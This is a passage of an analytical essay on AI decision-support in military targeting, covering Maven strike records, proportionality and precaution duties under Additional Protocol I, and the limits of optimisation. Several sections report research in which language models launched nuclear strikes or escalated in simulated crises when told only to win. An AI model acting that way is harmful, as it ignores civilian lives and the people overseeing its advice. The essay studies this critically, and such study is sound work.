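A proper comparison would start with a list of the strikes Maven contributed to. That information is classified, and for some strikes it may not exist. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

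Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. A record of that technology would not be difficult to keep, because the agency that Whitworth led already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. If staff had kept that notice attached to the target's file until the harm assessment was complete, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

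For each strike, researchers would also need to know what the software proposed, whether analysts corrected it and how long they spent reviewing it. They would need the rejected proposals just as much, because without them nobody can tell how often the software is wrong or how often people notice. The records would also have to include the rules of engagement, the approving officer's rank, the type of target and the number of people living nearby.

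With these records, researchers could compare similar strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules. Fewer civilian deaths per strike with Maven would support the military's claim of greater precision, even if total deaths rose because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike were higher with Maven, the review times would help show whether analysts had been rushed or had lacked anything to check the software against.

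Even with the military's logs, researchers would need independent accounts of who died, from relatives, hospitals and neighbours, because the logs may list civilians as fighters.

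## Legal judgments a commander must make

Better strike records would show whether a force kills fewer civilians with Maven than without it, but on their own they could not show whether a particular attack was lawful. That depends on what the people responsible did beforehand and what harm they could expect. An attack that kills several civilians may therefore be lawful, and one that kills nobody may be unlawful if the commander made no effort to find out who was there.

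### What Articles 51 and 57 require

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. Some of its rules also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which is based on what states generally do and accept as binding. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, says proportionality is one of these rules. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets probably is too.

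The harm covered by the proportionality rule in Article 51 includes civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, but the treaty sets no numerical limit and does not define "excessive" harm.

Article 57 requires attackers to verify targets, choose weapons that spare civilians, and refrain from or call off unlawful attacks. It also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. Attackers must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least.

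Even when a commander finds that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive, he must still take feasible precautions to reduce it. If a smaller bomb would destroy the same target and kill two people instead of six, he must use it where feasible. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* argues that commanders must exhaust such precautions before and during the proportionality assessment.

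The duties to verify targets, choose weapons carefully and refrain from excessive attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and governments argued over that phrase when they negotiated the treaty. According to Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Switzerland feared the phrase would burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations still wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. In a headquarters that uses targeting software, the duties can therefore fall on the staff who plan a strike, arguably including whoever sets the alert threshold, as well as on the commander who approves it.

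### The reasonable commander

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the legal test as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. The commander must assess the attack in good faith on the information known at the time, so a careful commander can pass the test even if deceived by the enemy. An honest commander can still fail it through carelessness.

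What the test requires depends on the circumstances rather than on a fixed threshold, and two reasonable commanders can reach different answers about the same attack. Vestner writes that most states want to keep the test at least partly subjective, and that the United States puts particular weight on good faith. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, the test applies whichever formula for human control a state prefers.

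Software could change what counts as reasonable, because that standard comes from how competent commanders train and work. If most officers accept a machine's casualty estimate within a minute, an officer who does the same will look normal. Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations may lose the ability to make complex proportionality assessments themselves. The standard could then fall as their skill declines, unless courts and military lawyers are willing to call a common practice unreasonable.

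### Estimates and judgments

Most legal questions about an attack combine something software can help to estimate with something a person still has to judge.

| Question | What software can estimate | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at the target? | How many people are there, and when they come and go | Whether the evidence is recent and complete enough to act on |
| What would the weapon do? | Blast, flying fragments and likely deaths | How much risk of error to accept |
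| What would stop working afterwards? | Which water pumps and clinics would lose power | How far to follow the chain of effects |
| What is the "military advantage"? | How long the attack would delay the enemy | How much the delay matters to the plan |
| Is a precaution "feasible"? | Its cost in time, ammunition and risk to troops | Whether sparing civilians is worth that cost |
| Is the harm "excessive"? | Nothing beyond the estimates above | Whether the advantage justifies the harm |

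Militaries already calculate much of what is in the middle column. Collateral damage estimation combines the number of people likely to be near a target with the weapon's effects. Vestner describes a widely used five-level method that draws on test data, past observations and simulations, and can estimate how many civilians are likely to be killed or injured. One American program uses the vehicles in an area to infer what kind of people live there.

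An estimate of deaths from a strike can be no more accurate than the head count it uses. Suppose staff expect ten people in a building at night and the blast model predicts that half of them would die, giving an estimate of five deaths. If another 30 people have taken shelter there, the same model should give 20, so the original estimate is too low by a factor of four even if the blast model is excellent.

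A single figure for expected deaths can also hide uncertainty. One strike may be almost certain to kill five people, while another has a 5% chance of killing 100 because nobody knows whether a shelter is occupied. Both average five deaths. A commander who sees only the average will not know that, in the second case, an hour of surveillance might show whether anyone is in the shelter.

Many of the deaths an attack causes may occur later and away from the target. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) explains that a power cut can stop water supplies and hospitals, and that the law requires attackers to take such indirect and delayed effects into account beforehand. Software could help identify these effects, since few officers can work out how damage to an electrical substation would affect a dialysis ward. But a casualty figure that covers only the explosion omits these deaths.

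Some militaries also set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike is predicted to kill fewer civilians than this number, an officer may approve it without asking a superior. The United States and its allies used such values against Islamic State, and Israel's limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike in October 2023 worked similarly.

A cut-off for expected civilian deaths determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. With a cut-off of five, a junior officer could approve a strike expected to kill three civilians in order to destroy a lorry full of tents. A low cut-off can protect civilians, since a cut-off of zero would send every strike expected to kill a civilian to someone more senior. But Dorsey argues that cut-offs encourage officers to treat the number as an allowance, and that commanders may stay close to an early machine estimate even when new information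 suggests a different one.

Ratios for a whole war are even less informative. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that in December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman called two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter a "tremendously positive" ratio. It acknowledges that he may have meant the separate law on self-defence. Article 51 applies to each attack, and an average of two civilians per fighter could include many lawful strikes and some grossly excessive ones.

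### Two strikes on the same bridge

A predicted death toll cannot by itself determine whether an attack is proportionate. In an invented example, an enemy brigade is due to cross a bridge tonight and surround a town that the commander's forces are holding. Destroying the bridge would delay the brigade by two days, long enough for reinforcements to arrive. Software predicts five civilian deaths in the houses beside the bridge, and the staff have found no feasible way to reduce that number. A reasonable commander could decide that this harm would not be excessive compared with the military advantage of the delay.

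A week later the brigade has crossed and the battle has moved on. A few enemy supply trucks still use the bridge, so it may remain a military objective, but destroying it would delay each truck by only 20 minutes because there is a ford one kilometre away. The weapon and the houses are the same, and the software again predicts five deaths. This time a reasonable commander should refuse the strike, because so short a delay does not justify those deaths.

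The casualty estimates for the two strikes are identical, and both may be accurate. The lawful answers differ because the delay matters more to the commander's plan in one case than in the other. A cut-off of ten estimated casualties would let the same junior officer approve both strikes, even if no one had told him about the ford.

Precautions can also change whether a strike is lawful. Suppose that on the first night the brigade cannot reach the bridge before dawn, and that a warning would give the families time to leave by midnight without endangering the attack. Striking at nine o'clock would then be unlawful even if five deaths were not excessive.

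### The argument against delegating proportionality

Many lawyers conclude that a commander cannot hand this judgment to software. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.
2. How much harm is excessive depends on context, including the wider plan.
3. The law places the duty to decide on persons.

The lack of a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage is hard to dispute. The US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war, which Vestner quotes, describes the comparison as "often between unlike quantities and values". But people often put unlike things on one scale, as health services do when they decide which drugs are worth buying. Vestner describes a computational model by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that does the same for proportionality. It gives numerical weights to civilian lives and property and to military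 gains, such as captured ground or lower enemy morale, and also includes probabilities.

Suppose such a model scores an attack's military advantage at 60 and predicts five civilian deaths. If each death has a weight of 10, the harm comes to 50 and the model permits the attack. Raising the weight to 15 brings the harm to 75, and the model rejects the same attack. The program can produce an answer without a common unit for military advantage and civilian harm because the person who chose the weights has already made the value judgment for every attack it assesses, perhaps years before anyone knew what those attacks would be.

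Judging the bridge does require context, but that is a weaker reason to keep software out than it used to be. Dorsey argues that such systems work within predefined parameters and cannot handle ambiguity, deception or incomplete intelligence. This describes older programs better than current ones. Machine-learning systems routinely give probabilities, and a current language model can identify from the operation order that the bridge no longer matters. A commander on his tenth approval of the hour may understand the plan less well than the software does. He may also know something that is not in any file, such as a ceasefire due at dawn that his superior mentioned on the phone. That is a good reason for a human check, but it weakens as the software is given more information, so it cannot justify a permanent ban on delegation.

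The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* maintains that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that computer outputs may inform those decisions but must not replace them.

Jensen disagrees. He reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, and he thinks autonomous systems may one day do it as well as people or better. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The negotiating history partly supports Jensen, because the delegates who argued about "those who plan or decide" were worried about rank, so their wording is weak evidence that they meant to rule out machines.

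But Jensen is writing about autonomous weapons. When software only advises, an officer still approves the attack and is plainly someone who decides on it. Even if a machine's analysis could satisfy Article 57, the officer would need good grounds for believing that it did. Commanders already delegate the analysis to staff and lawyers while keeping the duty themselves, and they can do the same with software.

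The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its defenders sometimes draw. A commander may use a program's casualty estimate, and may even consult its assessment of whether the harm would be excessive, as he would consult a lawyer's. But he must still reach his own view and be able to justify it for the specific attack. Whether he could face criminal charges for a wrong judgment is a separate question.

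If a program wrongly warns that a strike would cause excessive harm, the force may lose time or the target may escape, but if it wrongly reassures the commander, civilians may die. An army could therefore reasonably allow software to flag a strike as possibly disproportionate long before allowing it to clear one.

### Would software be more consistent?

Human judgment on proportionality is less reliable than its defenders might hope. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how experts, officers and ordinary people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

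The academics and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant factors better than the lay participants did. But given the same facts, neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would help find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't".

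If a legal judgment depends so heavily on who is on duty, civilians in similar danger get different protection. This is a serious argument for software, which could apply one standard to every case. Vestner suggests that the law itself would become more determinate if states agreed on specific values.

It is much harder to say what the software should learn. Developers can test a casualty estimate against the number of people who died, if somebody counts them, but they have no similar way to test a judgment that harm was "excessive". Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that the precise labels a system would need can exist, because the law is vague by design. A model trained on past decisions would learn from officers who disagree with one another, or would reproduce the habits of one army. Dorsey cites an ICRC warning that algorithms trained on overly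 permissive rules would spread death and destruction faster and more widely.

Consistency can also be consistently bad. An army that accepted 20 civilian deaths for every junior fighter would be applying a uniform standard.

Software could help more modestly by comparing cases. After a commander had recorded his own view, it might show him that in six similar cases his colleagues had accepted no more than two expected deaths. He could then explain any difference or reconsider. Showing him the comparison first would risk the anchoring that Dorsey describes.

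Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute instead concludes from the disagreement that applying the rule should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later work by some of the researchers, proposes viewing the rule through virtue ethics, which starts from the qualities of a good decision-maker instead of a formula. Both ideas make it more important that a commander really deliberates, since nobody can check the answer against an agreed number.

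### When a commander may rely on a system's output

The commander has to verify the target before weighing civilian harm. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is enough. Vestner expects armies to turn this into a number, such as 80% certainty, and argues that the threshold could never be below 50%. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold, arguing that it does not reflect how targeting works in practice.

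The certainty required before an attack depends partly on what else the attacker can do. Suppose well-tested software gives an 80% chance that a truck is carrying rockets. If the truck has stopped at a known firing site and could launch within two minutes, there may be no time for another check, and 80% may be enough. If it is parked for the night beside a block of flats and the attacker has a drone overhead, an hour of watching might show that it delivers bread. Attacking without that check would breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

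Verification also starts well before an officer considers a particular person or vehicle. In Wolf's account, someone first decides which groups are lawful targets, chooses whether people or software will look for their members, and selects the features that will distinguish them. People and software then classify individuals, and finally locate and identify them for attack. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets applies at every stage.

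In the officers' accounts of Lavender, errors arose at different stages. Labelling civil defence workers as Hamas operatives was a mistake about who was a lawful target or how to recognise one. Attacking a man who had been given a militant's old phone would be a mistake in identifying the target. The people who chose the labels, the data and the threshold could have reduced both kinds of mistake. Attackers also misidentified targets before AI. During the Kosovo war, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

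A commander does not need to understand a system's internal workings, any more than he needs to know how a radar is wired. An article in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, suggests that a good start is to know which data the system uses, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable. Simulations could teach him to recognise when the system behaves oddly. The article is favourable to Israeli practice but acknowledges that a system which cannot explain its outputs might hinder later investigations.

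The ICRC sets stricter conditions. It wants forces to test these systems rigorously for each task and setting before using them there, and developers to retest them when results in combat fall short. Test results can go out of date quickly in war because the enemy changes its behaviour to avoid detection. The ICRC also wants users to be able to see how old the underlying data are and to challenge the output, and it calls someone who launches an attack solely on a system's output a "human rubber stamp".

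A commander has stronger grounds for relying on the output when independent evidence supports it. Two programs that use the same phone records may agree because they make the same mistake.

### Does having the tool raise the standard?

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander's legal duty depends partly on the tools his force has. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that a commander must direct his forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets". If a headquarters has a program that reliably detects people entering a building and runs in a minute, a commander who leaves it switched off can hardly say he did everything feasible. The ICRC goes further and wants armed forces to consider designing tools specifically to protect civilians,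 for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising protective emblems.

An AI tool is not always the right method just because an army has it. Wolf imagines an army that can classify targets either slowly by hand or quickly with AI. If the slow method wrongly flags fewer civilians, choosing it is a possible precaution. The army must weigh the civilians it would spare against the military disadvantages, such as slower operations or real targets that escape. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when the humanitarian benefit outweighs those disadvantages. In 2024, when Maven was reportedly much less accurate than human analysts, an army would have struggled to justify using the software alone.

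Better software can also make ignorance harder to excuse. Suppose a recent photograph shows a playground beside a suspected headquarters. A commander may have had no practical way to find it in another agency's archive, but if it was one click away on the same platform as the target file, he will have more trouble arguing that it was not reasonably available. The strike on the school in Minab raises the same problem. Availability still has limits, because nobody can review a million images. An army that wants its commanders to make reasonable use of the information it holds has to build software that shows them the newest and most troubling evidence.

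Lack of time is a weaker excuse when the headquarters created the shortage. Wolf accepts that slower operations are a military disadvantage, but for a fixed building that disadvantage may be close to nothing. If staff have five minutes for such a target only because their commander ordered a thousand strikes that day, more checking may well have been feasible.

### How software could change the law

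Vestner argues that AI will change the law of targeting as well as its application. Treaties use open terms, but programmers need exact values, so armies that want software to apply the law will have to turn those terms into numbers. He imagines a certainty threshold for doubt, weights for excessive harm, and a threshold for feasibility. Under the last, staff might dismiss a precaution as not feasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicted sharply with military needs. Armies would probably also apply these values to attacks planned without AI, because one set of rules is simpler, and share them with allies, which would change the treaties' practical meaning without changing their wording.

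Vestner does not think this must make targeting less humane, but others are more worried. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection will gradually weaken if states accept probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes a trend of using humanitarian law to justify destruction, and cautions that software sold as more accurate will give this practice a new appearance of protecting people. Dorsey and Bo think such systems could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Dorsey, drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, says proportionality is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake.

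Numerical limits can be at least as strict as verbal ones. The word "excessive" has been flexible enough for armies to defend very different practices, and Vestner notes that states may prefer vague law because it leaves them more freedom. If an army published its numerical values, courts, allies and its own citizens could object to them. A secret value that nobody reviews is more dangerous. Under a 20% rule, staff could skip a warning that had a 15% chance of clearing a hundred people from a building, if giving it would also lose them the element of surprise.

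Language models weaken Vestner's premise that AI needs exact values. A model given the wording of Article 51 and the target file can write a page explaining why five deaths would not be excessive, without stating a threshold or weight that anyone could inspect. A commander who signs that page may leave a fuller record than one who relied on a cut-off value, but may have thought less about the attack. To judge the process, as Cohen proposes, investigators will need to know who wrote the reasons in the file and whether the commander had reached a view before reading them.

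## Why political and moral consequences resist optimisation

Software already finds good ways to assign weapons to targets. To find the best plan overall, it would also have to account for deaths, alliances, public anger and everything else that matters, including questions commanders face such as whether a two-day delay is worth five civilian lives. Critics argue that war cannot be reduced to an optimisation problem, but their argument combines several claims, some much stronger than others.

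### What an optimiser needs

An optimising system looks for the option with the highest score on an objective function, the formula whose value it tries to make as large as possible. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

Score = (w₁ × m₁) + (w₂ × m₂) + … + (wₙ × mₙ)

Each m measures how well an option does on one aim, such as days of delay to the enemy. Each w is a weight, or how much one unit of that measure counts. Harms have negative weights. For each option, the system multiplies each measure by its weight and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. If an option's outcome is uncertain, the system averages the totals for its possible outcomes, counting likely ones more heavily.

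The option with the highest score is sure to be the best one only if planners have:

1. a full list of aims
2. a measure for each aim
3. weights between the aims
4. weights that hold still for as long as the plan runs
5. a model that predicts how people will respond, including the enemy

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide decision-making into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgment, which they define as "the specification of payoffs". Estimating civilian deaths is prediction, while deciding how much a death counts is judgment. They expect machines to take over tasks with plentiful data and settled goals, such as logistics, and people to keep strategy and command, where data are sparse and goals are disputed. They also think AI helps little in choosing a force's objectives and limits, because these depend on political preferences and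 moral values. This last claim is dated, because current language models can suggest aims that a staff has overlooked or generate arguments for a different weighting, although they have no authority to adopt either.

### Three options and one weight

Suppose a commander has three ways to attack an enemy supply route. Her staff rate the military value of each option in points and estimate how many civilians it would kill. Each option's score is its military value minus w points for each expected civilian death, so w is the number of points she would give up to avoid one death.

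| Option | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score if w = 0.25 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | **8.5** | 4 | −2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 7.5 | **6** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

Choosing B over A gives up two points to avoid four deaths, or half a point per death, so A is best only if w is below 0.5. Choosing C over B gives up three points to avoid two deaths, or 1.5 per death, so C is best only if w is above 1.5, and B is best in between.

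The computer can rank the options only after someone has chosen the weight w. It could estimate w from past decisions, since officers who chose B over A in similar cases acted as if w were at least 0.5. But that estimate would only copy the officers' choices, whether or not they chose well.

The points for military value are also a judgment. If an officer raises A's value from 10 to 12, A becomes the best option for any w below 1. A commander who sets w at 0.8 would then get A instead of B, with four more expected deaths, even though nobody changed the weight on civilian lives.

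### Aims that nobody listed

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, described war as a continuation of policy by other means. On this view, a strike's value depends on the political purpose it serves, which may include keeping an ally, leaving a government able to rule afterwards, or giving the enemy an acceptable way to stop. If planners leave such an aim out of the formula that a system optimises, the system's recommendations will not account for it.

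Language models can disregard moral consequences that their objective omits. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told them to win and did not mention civilians or morality. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, so it was always the best move by that objective. Even in a scenario where the country was already winning comfortably and did not need to launch, four of the nine models launched in at least 87% of runs, whatever the language of the prompt.

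Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs of that scenario and in none of the Japanese ones. In 13 of the 30 English runs, its reasoning included moral terms that the prompt had not supplied. Only one of those 13 runs ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. Some models can therefore raise a consideration missing from their instructions, but a headquarters could hardly rely on this if it varies with the language. Touchent also found no such effect of language in five models.

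No real operation order would leave out civilians altogether, and commanders working without software forget aims too. A written list of aims is at least easier to inspect than a commander's unspoken one, and staff can add to it. So although no list is ever complete, this is not a special objection to software. The omissions become dangerous when an officer may reject the top-scoring plan only for a reason already on the list.

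### Measures that displace their purpose

In Vietnam, the United States needed a South Vietnamese government that could survive, but American commanders tracked progress partly by counting enemy dead, which was easier than measuring loyalty. Officers whose superiors judged them by the count had reasons to exaggerate it and to report dead villagers as guerrillas. A unit could report a high count while turning a district against the government it was there to protect.

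A measure can also fail when nobody is cheating. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes a program that some American units in Iraq used to pick the safest road for convoys, based on reports of attacks. The program recommended a road where insurgents then attacked a convoy and killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using that road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area, so there were no recent attacks to record.

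Engineers could have fixed that program by counting attacks per journey and flagging roads without recent journeys as unknown. Many bad measures can be fixed in similar ways, and they are not unique to AI, since armies used body counts without it. The problem is harder for aims such as legitimacy, for which every available measure is poor. People in a war zone, for example, may tell a pollster whatever seems safe. Staff who only half believe a poor measure will often ignore it when it conflicts with what they see, but an optimiser will follow it as far as the options allow, so a better search can increase the harm a bad measure does.

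### Weighing unlike things

Lawyers point out that military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. Philosophers argue more generally that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a single scale. Suppose a commander can either keep a besieged city's water plant running or end the siege a week sooner, and after careful thought she finds neither choice better. If the choices were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as ending the siege an hour earlier still, should decide the matter. Most people would still be torn, which suggests that the choices were not equal. Single numbers could not represent the values of these choices, because the numbers would have to be equal or one would have to be larger.

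One answer is that the commander has a weight but is unsure what it is. Another is that she has to choose anyway, and may not need an exact number. If she is confident that w lies between 0.6 and 1.2, B is the best of the three options and she doesn't need a more precise figure. A fourth option with a value of 7 and three expected deaths would be worse than B at any weight, because B does better on both counts. But if she can say only that w lies between 0.3 and 2, any of A, B and C could be best, and the calculation can't choose between them. Optimisation can therefore still help when values are incommensurable, though less in the hardest cases.

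Long-run harm is harder to weigh because much of it appears after planners have stopped counting. Families who flee may never return, and children who miss three years of school may never make them up. Suppose option B would also cut off a district's water for months, and the commander thinks this harm should lower B's score by two points. Then A is best if w is below about 0.83, C is best if w is higher, and B is not best at any weight. A formula that left out harm after the day of the strike would still recommend B to a commander whose weight was 1.

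Some limits should be constraints rather than weights. If bombing a hospital full of patients carries a penalty of 1,000 points, benefits worth 1,001 points outweigh it. A constraint removes the option before the software scores anything. Armies already use constraints, such as no-strike lists. Constraints also fit how most people think about some wrongs better than large penalties do.

But constraints do not remove the need for judgment. If the staff allow at most two expected deaths and rank the remaining options by military value, they get B, and if they allow none, they get C. The cap of two would also rank B above a plan with a value of 7.9 and no expected deaths, a ranking few commanders would want.

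### Weights that move

Political leaders change their aims during wars. In 1950, United Nations forces in Korea fought to drive the North Korean army out of the South. After the landing at Inchon they tried to unite the country, and after China intervened their governments eventually settled for a ceasefire near the old border. A plan that gave the most weight to a rapid advance north might have looked excellent in October but terrible in December. Clausewitz expected something like this, since he thought the value of the political aim should determine how much a state sacrifices for it, and that a state should make peace once the sacrifice exceeds that value.

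Software can recalculate a plan within seconds of a change in the weights given to political aims, which is faster than any staff. This removes much of the difficulty of changing priorities, provided that somebody tells the headquarters about the change. Leaders often shift their aims gradually and in private. They may also keep them vague on purpose, because two allies can support the same campaign for different reasons as long as nobody makes them rank those reasons. Setting exact weights would help planners but might split the alliance by forcing that ranking.

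### Predicting people and enemies

The American military used an algorithm to rate the security of Vietnamese hamlets. As Dell and Querubin explain, it combined answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). The computer rounded the score to a whole number, and Air Force planners saw only the rounded figure. According to the Cato Institute's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, a brief on the research, hamlet security was one factor in allocating each week's bombing missions.

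The rounding later let researchers test whether the bombing worked. Hamlets scoring 1.49 and 1.51 were nearly identical, but planners saw a 1 and a 2, and a low security score could lead to bombing. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2018) compared hamlets on either side of such thresholds and found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced noncommunist civic life.

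The score may have measured insecurity quite well. Planners were wrong to assume that bombing insecure hamlets would help, and a more accurate score would only have directed the bombs more precisely to places where they did harm. Researchers eventually measured this effect, so planners could in principle have modelled it, but the measurement came four decades after the war.

Enemies are harder to predict than villagers because they try to avoid being predicted. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem or feed the system false data. They also expect adversaries to attack the judgment behind the system, for example by stirring up moral controversy or dividing an alliance.

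In one simulated crisis, a prediction failed when circumstances changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In a game limited to 12 turns, Claude Sonnet 4 held a commanding lead on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full strategic strike and won. Its earlier restraint was real, but it was poor evidence of what an opponent would do when about to lose.

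People make this mistake too. Prediction is the requirement that better AI is most likely to help meet. Software can simulate thousands of crises where a staff can simulate three. But an enemy with similar software can use it to look for moves the other side would not expect.

### The weights inside a language model

A language model can recommend a course of action without explicit weights for the possible consequences. Its training gives it tendencies that work like weights, and simulated crises are one way to identify them.

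Earlier studies suggested that the models lean towards escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues with similar results for 12 newer models. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

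Other tests had milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose between courses of action in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in crisis exercises. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

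The difference probably comes largely from the set-up. Payne's models played to win over many turns against an opponent that retaliated, while models in the benchmark made a single choice. Neither set-up resembles a working headquarters, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The results show how much a recommendation can depend on details that no commander chose, but they do not show that language models are hawkish.

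Time pressure was one such detail. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne suspects that training had taught the model to treat avoiding escalation as a goal in itself until defeat was close, but cannot prove this without access to the training. If so, the developer's idea of good behaviour had become part of the objective function of the imaginary state the model was playing.

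The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check against. But a weighted sum gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, and an officer can read its weights.

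Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that such findings have caused too much alarm. In a version of Rivera's wargame, they told a small model to consider how to de-escalate before acting, which cut average escalation by 57%. Lowering the model's randomness setting cut it by 48%. These are easy changes that any staff could make, and they weaken the case for keeping language models out of planning.

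They do not show how much escalation is right. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the wargame did not measure whether each country achieved its aims, so nobody could tell whether the calmer model was wiser or only more passive. Telling a model to de-escalate is like raising w in the earlier example. Somebody has to decide how far to raise it, and that decision can easily go unnoticed when it is made in a sentence of a prompt.

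### Reasons, dignity and mercy

Another objection concerns what people owe to those they kill, and it would remain even if a formula's predictions were perfect. Pfaff, an ethicist at the US Army War College, draws on Immanuel Kant and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. They hold that anyone who harms a person must recognise them as a person and act for reasons that take this into account. Pfaff compares targeting with a court. A computer might weigh more evidence than a judge, but a defendant could not persuade it to consider a circumstance that nobody had thought relevant beforehand. He thinks leaving the judgment to the machine would seem wrong even if the machine judged correctly.

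Scharre finds the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre", since no tradition of war gives enemies a right to a dignified death. A man killed by a bomb does not know whether a person or a program selected him. Pfaff replies that the appeal to dignity concerns the attacker's reasons, not the victim's experience.

Pfaff accepts that a human who acts on a machine's recommendation can still respect the person targeted. Whether the human does so depends on what they have considered. An officer can justify attacking a particular man because he was carrying ammunition to the front, but not because the software gave him a score of 83. His family could not learn from the score what he had done, and the officer may not know either.

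A good counterargument rests on the philosopher Isaak Applbaum's idea, cited by Pfaff, that a rule which sometimes helps a person and never harms them can count as acting for that person's sake. If precise software only ever lowers people's risk, using it respects them, however impersonal it is. But a lower average death toll does not meet this demanding test if the software raises the risk for some people. The men in the car near Barisha, for example, were in danger because the Maven Smart System had detected a vehicle that human observers missed.

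Mercy is even harder to write into a formula. A soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy can decide not to, as Scharre's team did with the girl who was spotting for the Taliban. A programmed rule to spare children might save more lives than occasional acts of mercy would, but people often show mercy for reasons that nobody listed in advance. The same freedom also allows cruelty, and people in war have used it for both. This supports letting a human refuse a lawful strike for reasons the software does not recognise, but not letting the human add strikes that the rules exclude.

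### Good advice that nobody can explain

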